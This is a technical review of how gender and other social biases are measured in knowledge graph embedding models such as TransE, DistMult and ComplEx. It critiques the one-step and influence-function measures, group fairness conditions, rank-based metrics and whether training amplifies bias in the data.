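If the score is minus the squared distance, −‖h + r − t‖², the gradient of the gender gap is 2(m − f) and the occupation's score changes by

−4α(h + q − o)·(m − f) − 4α²‖m − f‖².

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, derived the first term, which contains the person's vector h. (Their appendix loses the minus sign, but the equation in the main text is right.) The second term is a small constant, the same for every person and occupation. In the toy graph, with α = 0.01, the changes are:

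| | Engineer, dot product | Nurse, dot product | Engineer, squared distance | Nurse, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.010 | −0.008 | 0.086 | 0.014 |
| Ben | 0.010 | −0.008 | −0.010 | −0.082 |
| Average | 0.010 | −0.008 | 0.038 | −0.034 |

Ben's gender coordinate is 0.6 and engineer's is 0.5, so pushing him towards "male" moves him further from the occupation and lowers his score for it. Ana's coordinate is lower than nurse's, so the same push brings her closer to nurse.

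The average now depends on who is in the graph. If 78% of the people were like Ben, as the share of men in Wikidata suggests, the score for engineer would drop from 0.038 to 0.012 and the score for nurse from −0.034 to −0.060. Every occupation's score drops by the same amount, because the average person's position affects all the scores equally. The ranking stays the same and still depends only on (m − f)·o, but the zero point moves, so a negative score no longer shows that an occupation leans female.

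#### What happened when others reused it

*Diversity matters* (2023) is the latest study found that applies the one-step measure to a new graph. *Diversity matters* used Wikidata entries from 13 countries and regions, trained a single TransE model and a single ComplEx model on all of them together, and then ranked the occupations of each place separately. The two models' lists hardly overlapped. The study reports this as Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on either. The last column below adds what two random lists of 80 would give:

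| Place | Occupations | Male top 80 | Female top 80 | Random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 | about 0.67 |
| India | 430 | 0.09 | 0.16 | about 0.10 |
| Japan | 683 | 0.05 | 0.13 | about 0.06 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.01 | 0.05 | about 0.02 |

The study singles out Kenya's high overlap, but two lists of 80 drawn from only 100 occupations would overlap that much by chance. On the male side, the two models agree no better than random lists would in most places, and on the female side they agree somewhat better. Fisher and colleagues found far more agreement in FB3M. The difference may arise because the later study used vectors of 100 numbers instead of 200, trained with far fewer false triples, or because it included occupations with as few as one man and one woman.

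The study also found that ComplEx's lists differed more between countries than TransE's did, and concluded that ComplEx favours occupations specific to a country. But the algebra suggests that the lists differ only because each place has its own set of occupations, since ComplEx's scores don't depend on the person and every occupation therefore has the same score in all 13 places.

In 2021, Keidar and colleagues applied the measure to four embedding models and found that the most biased relation differed between models. Kraft and Usbeck concluded that the measure should be used only for comparisons within one type of embedding. More recent work, such as the 2025 Wikidata audit by Das and Soni, uses other measures.

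### Flipping the gender and retraining

The one-step measure changes a vector after training has finished. Du and colleagues instead measure the effect of the gender fact itself by training the model twice, once with (Ana, gender, female) and once with (Ana, gender, male), and keeping all other triples the same. Their individual measure is the squared-distance error for (Ana, profession, engineer) in the female version minus the same error in the male version. A positive value means that the model predicts the occupation less well when Ana is recorded as female.

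Retraining a model on millions of triples for each person would take far too long. They used influence functions instead, a technique from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example changed. For TransE on FB5M this gave a short formula:

individual bias ≈ −4(h + q − o)·(m − f) / (|G| nₕ), with nₕ = Nₕ − 2|G|/|E|.

Here |G| is the number of triples in the graph, |E| is the number of entities and Nₕ is the number of links the person has. Apart from constants, this is the one-step measure divided by Nₕ. When a person has many links, many facts constrain their vector, so flipping one fact moves it less.

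Using the published size of FB5M, 2|G|/|E| is about 9. If two people were at the same position, one with 20 links and the other with 200, their one-step scores would be the same but their individual scores would differ by a factor of about 18. The formula fails for people with around nine links or fewer, because nₕ becomes zero or negative. Du and colleagues added a positive constant to nₕ to prevent this, so the scores of people with few links depend on the constant.

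For journalists, the two measures mostly agreed. The exceptions were people with a clearly positive one-step score but an individual score near zero. Du and colleagues took them to be well-connected people whose bias the one-step measure overstates.

The formula is an approximation. It keeps only the diagonal of the matrix that describes how the parameters affect one another, so it ignores any change that reaches Ana through her neighbours in the graph. Du and colleagues found that their influence estimates matched the results of real retraining well, but they tested this for their group-level measure, not for flipping one person's gender.

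### Agreement with the census

To test the measures against the real labour market, Du and colleagues correlated each occupation's bias score with its share of men in 2018 US census data, matching the occupations to FB5M's by hand. An occupation's score was either a plain average over everyone who has that occupation or a weighted average, which adds the mean for men to the mean for women so that both genders count equally however few women there are.

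| Measure | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| One-step measure | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Individual measure | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The toy graph shows why weighting helps. Training pulls an occupation's vector towards the people who hold it, so the remaining distance, averaged over all of them, is close to zero. Suppose 96% of engineers are men placed like Ben and 4% are women placed like Ana, as in Wikidata's gender split. The plain average of the squared-distance scores is then −0.006, which would make engineer a female occupation. Nurse gets +0.005, which would make it a male one. Adding the mean for men to the mean for women instead gives 0.077 for engineer and −0.067 for nurse. The effect is weaker in real vectors, where the plain average still had a correlation of 0.47, but weighting improved the result, as expected.

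The individual measure correlates with the census data slightly more strongly than the one-step measure does (0.61 against 0.59), but the difference is too small to be meaningful. The reported correlations and p-values imply about 40 occupations, and with so few, a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8 could easily produce 0.61. Adjusting for links may still be right in principle, but the census comparison provides no evidence for it.

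Du and colleagues read the correlations as evidence that the measures are valid. The correlations do give some support, because a measure that returned noise would not correlate with the census. Kraft and Usbeck found that no other study they reviewed had tried to check its measure against data from outside the embeddings. Most researchers accept a measure if its results match familiar stereotypes.

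Comparing the measure's scores with census data tests the vectors at least as much as the measure. FB5M records more male engineers than female ones, as does the census, and a model trained on FB5M learns the pattern. A simple count of men and women per occupation in the graph might match the census just as well, but the study doesn't report that comparison. If the vectors were perfectly neutral, a good measure should return zero for every occupation, and its correlation with the census would vanish even though it was working correctly. A correlation of 0.6 therefore shows that gender differences in these vectors resemble those in the US labour market. It can't show that the measure detects unfair treatment, because an occupation that is female by definition, such as nun, would raise the correlation as much as nurse would.

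A more direct check would be to retrain the model with the gender of a few hundred people flipped and compare the result with the formula's. This would test whether the measure captures what it is meant to, but not whether the bias is unfair.

### Can gender change while everything else stays the same?

Both measures rely on a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if some fact were different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) calls a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The paper argues against relying on an average effect because opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as with Ana and Ben's opposite scores for engineer under squared distance.

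The two measures differ in what they hold fixed. The one-step measure changes Ana's whole vector, which the model uses for every relation, and keeps all other vectors the same. In dot-product TransE, the nudge that raises the score of (Ana, profession, banker) by 0.121 also raises the score of (Ana, spouse, banker) by 0.121, because the change in score doesn't depend on the relation. The nudge therefore makes Ana's vector slightly more male in every respect that the model associates with men.

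The measure of Du and colleagues changes only the triple that records a person's gender. If it changes Ana from a woman to a man, the graph still contains her given name and any recorded prize for actresses or place in a women's football team. If those facts also encode her gender in the model, most of the effect of gender remains and the measure understates it.

Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the effect of a sensitive attribute can be cleanly isolated. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The overall gap arose because more women applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. A causal model treats sex and choice of department as distinct variables and separates the direct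 effect of sex from the effect that passes through the department. This requires modularity, the assumption that a researcher can change one part of the model and leave the rest intact.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that mathematics being a "male" subject is part of what sex means in our society, not a separate effect of it. They compare sex with religion. Catholicism doesn't cause the belief in papal infallibility, because such beliefs and practices make it the religion it is. Fisher's comparison of religions has the same problem. Moving a person towards Catholicism raises the score for Catholic priest, and it makes little sense to ask how much of that rise is due to religion alone.

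One reply is based on field experiments. In a 2004 study, employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and similar résumés. *Counterfactual Fairness* treats these experiments as changing one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that this is circular, because researchers have to define race before they can claim to have changed it.

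Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a way to keep asking the causal question. They treat race or gender as a summary of many lower-level features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. To change someone's gender, the researcher must change some of the features that make it up and state which ones. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues accept that this choice is partly a moral judgement and that different choices can give different verdicts on whether discrimination occurred. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead avoids modularity by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which leave the causal laws unchanged and trace a person's membership of another group back to the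 earlier circumstances that would have to differ.

The choice of causal model can greatly change the estimated effect of a sensitive attribute. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compared two causal models of the same decisions, one with a direct path from gender to the outcome and one without. At the same decision threshold, the counterfactual gender gap was −0.150 with the direct path and +0.037 without it. The paper argues that choosing between the models is a normative judgement.

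Applying the approach of Mossé and colleagues to a knowledge graph would mean listing the triples that make up a person's recorded gender. A researcher could flip only the gender triple, as Du and colleagues do, then also change the given name, then also the awards and teams that admit only women, and report how the score for the occupation "engineer" changes at each step. No study of knowledge graph embeddings appears to have done this.

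## Differences between groups in what the model predicts

The one-step measure and the measure by Du and colleagues both require imagining a person with a different gender, and researchers disagree about what else would have to change. Comparing groups avoids that problem because it changes no one and simply checks whether the model's answers for the women in the graph differ from its answers for the men. Because it uses only the answers, it also works for predictors that have no person vectors to adjust. But answers can differ between groups in several ways, and a model can look fair in one respect and unfair in another.

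### Three conditions that can disagree

Suppose a model predicts which people in a graph are engineers. Demographic parity requires it to label the same share of each group as engineers, regardless of who actually is one. Equal opportunity requires it to identify the same share of the actual engineers in each group, so that recall (also called the true positive rate) is equal. Predictive parity requires the same share of its engineer predictions to be correct in each group, so that precision is equal.

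Let ŷ be the predicted occupation, y the true one, s the group and a an occupation. Each condition requires one probability to be the same for every s:

- demographic parity: P(ŷ = a | s)
- equal opportunity: P(ŷ = a | y = a, s)
- predictive parity: P(y = a | ŷ = a, s)

Some invented counts show how the three can disagree about one model:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Real engineers | 40 | 8 |
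| People the model picks as engineers | 40 | 12 |
| Correct picks | 30 | 6 |
| Share picked (demographic parity) | 40/200 = 0.20 | 12/200 = 0.06 |
| Recall (equal opportunity) | 30/40 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Precision (predictive parity) | 30/40 = 0.75 | 6/12 = 0.50 |

Demographic parity shows a gap of 0.14 in favour of men, while equal opportunity shows no gap. Predictive parity does not hold, because the model is wrong about half of the women it picks and a quarter of the men.

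The right condition depends on the use. If a program adds the model's answers to the graph, low recall for women leaves female engineers out. An editor who checks each suggestion by hand loses more time to low precision. Demographic parity suits cases where the graph's record is the problem, as when a site recommends careers. It is also the condition that neutral embeddings guarantee, since a classifier can't treat groups differently on average if nothing in its input differs between them. But meeting it can require wrong predictions. To pick 20% of the women as well, this model would have to pick 40 of them, at least 32 wrongly.

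A stricter condition, equalized odds, requires both equal recall and equal false positive rates, so the model must also wrongly pick the same share of non-engineers in each group. If the model dropped four of its wrong picks among the women, its precision and recall would both be 0.75 for both groups. But it would still wrongly pick 10 of the 160 men who aren't engineers (6%) and 2 of the 192 women who aren't (1%). Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that when the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect model can't have equal precision, recall and false positive rates across them.

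Recall and precision also compare predictions with the graph, which is incomplete. If editors leave out more occupations for one group than for others, correct predictions of the missing occupations count as errors, and precision for that group looks lower than it is.

### Three scores on four embedding models

Keidar and colleagues brought this kind of comparison to knowledge graph embeddings in 2021. They used four models: TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, which treats a relation as a rotation instead of a shift. They trained the models on FB15K-237 and used pretrained vectors for Wikidata5m. A classifier then predicted each person's profession from the person's vector. The classes were the five most common professions in FB15K-237, or the ten most common in Wikidata5m, plus "other".

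For each relation that might be sensitive, they calculated three scores:

1. Demographic parity distance. Take one value of the relation, such as "female". For each profession, find the difference between the share of these people and the share of everyone else for whom the classifier predicts it. Ignore the signs and add the differences up.
2. "Predictive parity distance". Do the same, but count only people who really have the profession.
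3. The one-step measure, which needs no classifier.

For a relation with many values, such as nationality, they averaged over the values.

Keidar and colleagues describe the second score as a comparison of precision, but their formula, P(ŷ = a | y = a, s), gives recall because it considers only people who truly have profession a. So the score measures violations of equal opportunity. For the engineers in the table above, the gap in recall is 0, while the gap in precision is 0.25. The table below therefore calls this score the recall gap.

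| Score on FB15K-237 | Relation | TransE | ComplEx | DistMult | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity distance | Gender | 0.127 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| | Languages | 0.190 | 0.201 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| | Nationality | 0.280 | 0.361 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| Recall gap | Gender | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| | Nationality | 0.267 | 0.296 | 0.215 | 0.368 |
| One-step measure | Gender | 1.566 | 0.047 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
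| | Languages | 0.824 | 0.293 | 0.077 | 0.012 |
| | Nationality | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.007 |

Half of the demographic parity distance is the share of one group's predictions that would have to change for the two groups to match. That share was 6% to 10% for gender and 14% to 18% for nationality. The recall gap for languages was zero.

The measured gender differences are small, but they may be understated because the classifier was weak. It was right about half the time, and its recall averaged 0.33 to 0.36 over the six classes, compared with 0.17 for random guessing. Keidar and colleagues point out that a classifier that guesses at random has a low demographic parity distance whatever the vectors contain. The classifier also grouped all the rarer professions as "other", which hides any gender differences between them.

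The Wikidata5m results don't cover gender because the dataset leaves out that relation. The closest substitute is given name, which scored about as high as country of citizenship (0.52 to 0.55). Sport scored 0.64 to 0.78, but its recall gap was exactly zero in all four models. Four different models are unlikely to recognise every profession equally well in every sport. A likelier reason is that almost everyone with a recorded sport is an athlete, which leaves too few people in other professions to compare.

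#### Why the classifier scores agreed and the one-step measure did not

In all four models, demographic parity distance was lowest for gender, higher for languages and highest for nationality, while the recall gap was lowest for languages and highest for nationality. On the one-step measure, bias was highest for gender in TransE and DistMult, and for languages in ComplEx and RotatE. The caption to the results says that nationality has the highest bias in every embedding, but this is true only of the two scores that use a classifier.

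Those two scores agree across models because they always compare the predicted professions of the same people. All four models learned from the same triples, and the classifier learned to reproduce the professions in the graph. If actors are more common among the Americans in FB15K-237 than among the English, any classifier that works at all will predict "actor" for a larger share of the Americans, however the model arranges its vectors. Keidar and colleagues suggested that the common pattern comes from the data or the classifier.

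The one-step measure uses each model's own score function, so its units differ between models. The score for gender is about 150 times as high for TransE as for RotatE. The units don't affect how relations rank within one model, but the size of the step can. In dot-product TransE, the step is proportional to the difference between two value vectors, such as male minus female. A relation whose values have long vectors, or vectors that are far apart, gets a bigger step and usually a higher score, even if it has little to do with professions. The length of these vectors depends on the model and its training.

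The ComplEx model probably also failed to train properly. Its hits@1, hits@3 and hits@10 are all 0.183, so it never ranked a right answer between second and tenth, which is typical of a model that gives many candidates the same score. Its one-step scores may therefore be mostly noise, although the classifier still guessed professions from its vectors about as well as from those of the other models.

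The one-step measure was steadier within a single relation. "Model" and "pin-up model" were among the five most female professions in every embedding except ComplEx, and "mathematician" leaned English rather than American in all four. Some rankings were still odd. ComplEx and DistMult both listed "Prime Minister of Canada" among the five most female professions, although only one woman has held the office. The measure is more useful for comparing professions under one relation than for the study's purpose of deciding which relation to debias.

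### Predictors that also use text

The models discussed so far learn only from triples. Many newer link predictors also use descriptions of the entities, which a pre-trained language model turns into vectors. Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) were the first to compare gender bias between the two types, in *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*. Their method works on any link predictor. They gave the model an incomplete triple (person, occupation, ?), treated its top-ranked answer as its prediction, and compared the predictions for men and women.

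They built their own dataset because Wikidata5m lacks the gender relation. They kept only the triples about people, added gender facts from a January 2022 copy of Wikidata, and took a random sample of 3.1 million of the roughly 11 million triples. The sample covers 1.27 million people. They used 5% of it for testing, including 3,763 occupation triples. They knew the person's gender for only 1,020 of these (871 men and 149 women), probably because the random sampling had removed the other gender triples. Eight occupations had more than 100 test triples each, and they grouped the rest into a ninth class, "other".

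Three of the predictors tested, TransE, DistMult and RotatE, use only the graph. The fourth, SimKGC, was tested in two versions. It uses the language model BERT to turn the person's description and the relation into one vector and the candidate answer into another, and scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between them. SimKGC ranked the correct tail first for 60% of test triples, compared with 32% for TransE, the best of the other three.

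| Model | Gap in "selection rate" | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.51 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| DistMult | 0.47 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| RotatE | 0.32 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| SimKGC, version 1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| SimKGC, version 2 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The figures don't support Schwertmann and colleagues' conclusion that the models with a language model were more biased and that the others came close to being unbiased. The graph-only models have small gaps in precision and recall because they hardly predict occupations at all. DistMult's figures are almost exactly what a model would get by predicting "other" for everyone. Such a model has a recall of 1 for "other" and 0 for the eight named occupations, which averages 0.111. Its average precision is a ninth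 of the share of people whose occupation is "other", or 0.043 for men and 0.047 for women. Schwertmann and colleagues called the graph-only results "dismal", but still counted the small gaps as a sign of low bias.

The "selection rate" isn't demographic parity either, although the paper's formula for it is correct. The reported rates for men and women always add up to 1, so they must be the shares of men and women among the people whom the model assigns to an occupation. Since 85% of the test cases are men, a model that ignored gender would have a gap of about 0.70. Every model in the table has a smaller gap. The largest, 0.57 for SimKGC, is the closest to the split in the data and exceeds TransE's by only 0.06.

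The two quantities can even show bias in opposite directions. In the test data, 19 of the 33 novelists (58%) are men, but 9.4% of the women are novelists, compared with 2.2% of the men. A model that predicted every occupation correctly would therefore show a male bias for novelists by the paper's measure and a female bias by demographic parity.

SimKGC's gap in recall favours women, whose occupations the model recognised more often than men's. This is the opposite of the harm that Schwertmann and colleagues set out to look for. However, the average gives each occupation equal weight, and the test data contain only one female footballer and no female screenwriters. Whether the model got that one footballer right changes women's average recall by 0.11, about as much as the reported gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. Their method also counts only the occupations in the test data as correct, so predicting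 an occupation that a woman has in the training data counts as a mistake. This probably explains some of the women whom the second version of SimKGC "wrongly" labelled as screenwriters, who made up 20% of the people it gave that label.

### Gender and age in 21 countries and regions

In 2025 Das and colleagues applied equal opportunity and equalized odds to Wikidata entries from 21 countries and regions, in the experiment described earlier, where a classifier had to recover hidden occupation triples. They chose four models of different types: the standard TransE and DistMult; CompGCN, which builds each entity's vector by combining those of its neighbours in the graph; and GeKC, which turns an embedding model into one that can generate triples.

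GeKC had the largest gender gap in recall, missing a larger share of women's real occupations than of men's. False positive rates barely differed by gender, so GeKC did not give women more false occupations. DistMult had the largest difference in false positive rates, wrongly assigning an occupation to 17% of men and 20% of women.

The age comparison covers people who were 19 to 45 and people who were 60 to 90 in January 2024, and leaves out everyone in between to make the contrast clearer.

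| Model | Recall, younger | Recall, older | False positives, younger | False positives, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| DistMult | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| CompGCN | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GeKC | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The gaps between older and younger people are small, and their direction depends on the model. TransE and DistMult give older people more false occupations, while CompGCN and GeKC give them fewer. Differences were larger for individual occupations. Tennis player, boxer and police officer were "young-biased" almost everywhere, and sports commentator and computer scientist "old-biased".

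The threshold for these labels differed between gender and age. For gender, an occupation counted as biased if its gap in recall was above the average gap minus one standard deviation. For age, the gap had to be above the average plus one standard deviation. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 84% of them exceed the gender threshold and about 16% exceed the age threshold, so the numbers of gender-biased and age-biased occupations aren't comparable.

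#### Do the biases divide North from South?

Das and colleagues' main claim is that the pattern of bias separates the Global North from the Global South. For each place, they counted how many occupations fell under each of their five labels (two kinds of male bias, two kinds of female bias, and neutral). They then grouped places with similar counts, separately for each embedding model.

For gender, all four models put Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US in a northern group, and Arabia, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey in a southern one. The other eight places changed groups depending on the model. CompGCN put New Zealand, South Korea and Israel with the South and Brazil with the North, while GeKC put Spain and Russia with the South. Das and colleagues show that the groups differ in average wealth, but the division is less tidy than their paper's title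 suggests.

The amount of data may explain part of this grouping of countries. The counts are totals, not percentages, so a country with hundreds of recorded occupations gets much larger numbers than one with a few dozen. Rich countries tend to have more entries in Wikidata. This could explain why New Zealand, rich but small, ended up with the South in two models, and why Brazil, poorer but large, ended up with the North under DistMult and CompGCN. Dividing each count by the country's number of recorded occupations could test this. The countries in TransE's main northern group also had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.87 in its southern group.

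### When the answer is a ranked list

All three studies turn link prediction into classification, where an answer is either right or wrong. But a link predictor produces a ranked list, and a right answer in second place is far more useful than one in 900th place. In *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025) argue that demographic parity is a poor measure for such lists.

In networks of people, a model can recommend new links such as friendships. Researchers usually sort the possible links into two classes, those within a group and those between groups, and require the model to predict both equally often. This condition, called demographic parity, puts links between two men in the same class as links between two women, so a model can satisfy it while recommending many of the former and almost none of the latter. Demographic parity also ignores order. A list can put every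 link between groups at the bottom, where few users look, and still satisfy it.

Mattos and colleagues instead use a measure from research on search results, normalised cumulative KL divergence (NDKL). At each position k in the list, it compares the mix of groups among the first k results with a target mix π. The comparison uses the KL divergence, D(p ‖ π) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/πᵢ), which is 0 when the two mixes are the same. NDKL is a weighted average of these divergences, in which the top positions count most:

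NDKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1), with Z = Σₖ 1/log₂(k + 1).

Suppose a model answers (?, profession, engineer) with two men and two women, and the target is an equal split. The order man, woman, man, woman gives an NDKL of 0.28, and the order man, man, woman, woman gives 0.45. Demographic parity is the same for both lists. The order woman, man, woman, man also gives 0.28, so NDKL doesn't indicate which group is ranked higher. It also can't reach 0 here, because one group has to come first.

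Their debiasing method, MORAL, trains a separate predictor for each type of pair and fills the list one place at a time, always choosing the type of link that brings the mix closest to the target. It had the lowest NDKL on all six social and credit networks, between 0.01 and 0.04, as expected of a method that builds its list to keep this divergence low. The better evidence for MORAL is that its top 1,000 predictions stayed accurate, with a precision of at least 0.95 on five networks and 0.80 on the sixth.

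#### What this means for knowledge graphs

None of the six networks is a knowledge graph, and only part of the argument applies to knowledge graphs. The objection about pairs applies only to relations that join two people, such as "spouse" or "student of". An occupation has no gender, so a link such as (Ana, profession, engineer) is neither within a group nor between groups.

The objection about order applies fully. For queries like (?, profession, engineer), the candidates are people, and NDKL can be used unchanged. For queries like (Ana, profession, ?), the candidates are occupations, so the list contains no groups to count. The natural alternative is to calculate MRR separately for men and women, which amounts to a rank-aware version of equal opportunity. In the toy graph, "engineer" is in the top two for both Ana and Ben, so a top-two test would miss the difference between her reciprocal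 rank of 0.5 and his of 1. None of the three studies above reports MRR by gender.

Choosing the target is harder. Mattos and colleagues use the mix already present in the graph, which would preserve the skew that worries researchers. In the 2019 Wikidata count, 96% of engineers were men. With that target, the divergence at the first position is 3.2 if a woman is listed there and 0.04 if a man is, so NDKL would give a worse score to a list that starts with a female engineer. The formula accepts any target, so a researcher could instead use the gender split in the whole population or in the labour market, but this again requires a judgement about what the list ought to look like.

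Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, add that demographic parity ignores where people are in a network. A model can achieve it by adding links between groups in neighbourhoods that are already mixed, while leaving a segregated cluster segregated. The authors measure the gap separately for people two steps apart, three steps apart and so on. In a knowledge graph, any two men are at most two steps apart because both link to the entity "male", so the method would need to ignore such hubs when measuring distance.

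*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) lets researchers vary how much credit a model gets for predicting common facts. Changing this credit changed the ranking of the six models compared. The paper doesn't separate people by social group, but combining its measure with MRR by gender would help to answer the open question of whether popularity contributes to gaps between men and women. If a gap shrank when common facts counted for less, part of it would come from popularity and not from gender as such.

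### Graphs that language models write

Language models can now also produce triples without a ranking step. No study published by late 2026 appears to have measured whether they complete knowledge graphs less well for some social groups than for others. The closest evidence comes from successive versions of GPTKB.

Gender entries in GPTKB have shifted from mostly female to mostly male. The first version, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), had 15,000 female and 8,000 male entries. Version 1.5 had 196,000 female and 168,000 male, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. Version 2.0, from *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), has 34,000 female and 70,000 male. It also has 86,000 entries for the US and 1,000 for China.

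These totals are hard to interpret. The construction method changed along with the models, so the reversal may be weak evidence about the models. The first version contained 281,000 people and gave a gender for at most about 8% of them. Its ratio therefore reflects how often the model mentioned a woman's gender, not how many women it listed.

A balanced total can also include skewed occupations. For every man in the occupation, Version 1.5 had 39.5 female nurses and 0.38 female software engineers. The 2019 Wikidata count had about nine female nurses for every male one. The reported figures are counts, so they don't show whether the model is wrong more often about women or leaves out more facts about them.

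Measuring that requires recall and precision. *Beyond Questions* (2026) calculated both for facts stated by language models, but grouped entities by popularity, measured by the number of statements in their Wikidata entries. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular entities and 39% of those about the most popular, while its precision stayed between 75% and 79%. DeepSeek V3.2's recall rose similarly, from 26% to 36%. Llama 4 Scout recalled 8% or less at every level of popularity. Repeating the experiment with men and women of equal popularity would show whether gender itself makes a difference.

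## Whether the bias comes from the data or the embedding model

The gaps between men and women described so far could come from the graph or the learning method. One position is that the model only reproduces a skew already in the graph, in which case a better graph is enough to remove the gaps. The other is that training alters the skew and may amplify it. If training adds a skew of its own, even a balanced graph will lead to biased predictions.

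Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, argue that the bias comes from the data, and that a human expert has to make sure the data suit the purpose. They counted roughly 9 million people in Wikidata in March 2021, of whom 20% were researchers, probably because volunteers had imported scientific authors in bulk. Radstok and colleagues call this availability bias, where some facts are included because they were easy to import. They also describe interest bias, where the editors' interests determine what the graph covers.

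The simplest test of the two positions is to compare a group's share of the predictions with its share of the data. A stronger test is to balance the data, retrain the model and compare again. Training several models on the same graph also helps, because a difference between them can't come from the graph.

### Predictions compared with the graph

Radstok and colleagues trained TransE and DistMult on each of two small graphs, an extract of Wikidata with 4,905 men and 717 women and an extract of DBpedia with 6,767 men and 1,087 women. They then found the 100 people each model ranked as most likely to hold each of the five most common occupations. In the Wikidata extract, 13% of politicians were women. Women made up 20% of the 100 people TransE ranked as most likely to be politicians, and 17% of the 100 DistMult ranked highest.

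Two graphs, two models and five occupations give 20 such comparisons. Women's share of the predictions was higher than their share of the data in 15 of them, equal in two and lower in three. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are mostly in the same direction. The models slightly reduced the skew, and Radstok and colleagues concluded that the models were less biased than the data.

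Schwertmann and colleagues found something similar in 2023 for the second version of SimKGC, the predictor that also uses descriptions of people. Averaged over nine occupation classes, women made up 23% of the people it assigned an occupation, compared with 15% in the test data. For poets, the figures were 40% and 25%, but that comparison rests on only 28 poets, so a few predictions could have changed it.

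Bourli's master's thesis, *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2021), came to the opposite conclusion, reporting that the embeddings amplified the bias in many cases. Bourli tested TransE and TransH for gender bias on part of Wikidata, and for bias by religion, nationality and ethnicity on a small Freebase extract. If 90% of the people in an occupation are men, Bourli expects nine men among the top ten predictions and counts any more than that as amplification.

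The test is limited because Bourli averaged the result over the five most biased occupations, which may not be typical. The Freebase lists also contained only five to ten people, so one person could change a group's share by 10 to 20 percentage points. Kraft and Usbeck cite an earlier paper by Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura as the only work that compared a model's bias with the frequencies in the graph, and conclude that training amplifies bias. But Radstok and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and mostly found the reverse.

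### Balancing the graph and retraining

Radstok and colleagues first tried to balance the vectors directly with SMOTE, a standard method that creates new examples of a rare class by interpolating between existing ones. The predictions stayed unbalanced. The researchers suspected that the new vectors for women fall in the same cluster as the existing ones. In the toy graph, for example, any point between two women at −0.6 on the gender coordinate is also at −0.6.

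They then added real women from the full Wikidata and DBpedia. For each occupation, they looked for women whose entries used many of the relations in the small graph, and kept those whose facts pointed to entities already in that graph. This raised the number of women in the Wikidata extract from 717 to 3,610. For DBpedia, they also removed some of the men. Some occupations stayed uneven, and DBpedia still had only 31 women among 219 sports managers.

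The table gives averages over the five occupations, calculated from the published counts. The gap is the absolute difference between women's share of the data and their share of the predictions.

| Graph and model | Women in data, before | Women predicted, before | Women in data, after | Women predicted, after | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, TransE | 8% | 12% | 47% | 57% | 3.9 | 15.1 |
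| DBpedia, DistMult | 8% | 10% | 47% | 39% | 1.7 | 9.7 |
| Wikidata, TransE | 20% | 22% | 40% | 65% | 2.6 | 24.6 |
| Wikidata, DistMult | 20% | 20% | 40% | 56% | 3.4 | 15.9 |

Balancing the data made the models predict far more women in every case, so the data matter. But the gap between the data and the predictions also widened every time.

Radstok and colleagues suggest that the larger number of people made the predictions more variable. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because a share close to half has much more room to vary than a share close to zero. But chance can't explain the largest gaps. After balancing, women were 49.5% of the footballers in the Wikidata extract but 92% of TransE's predictions. If TransE had picked 100 footballers at random, the share of women would typically have been within about five points of 49.5%. Chance would also produce gaps in both directions, but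 in the balanced Wikidata extract both models overpredicted women in all five occupations.

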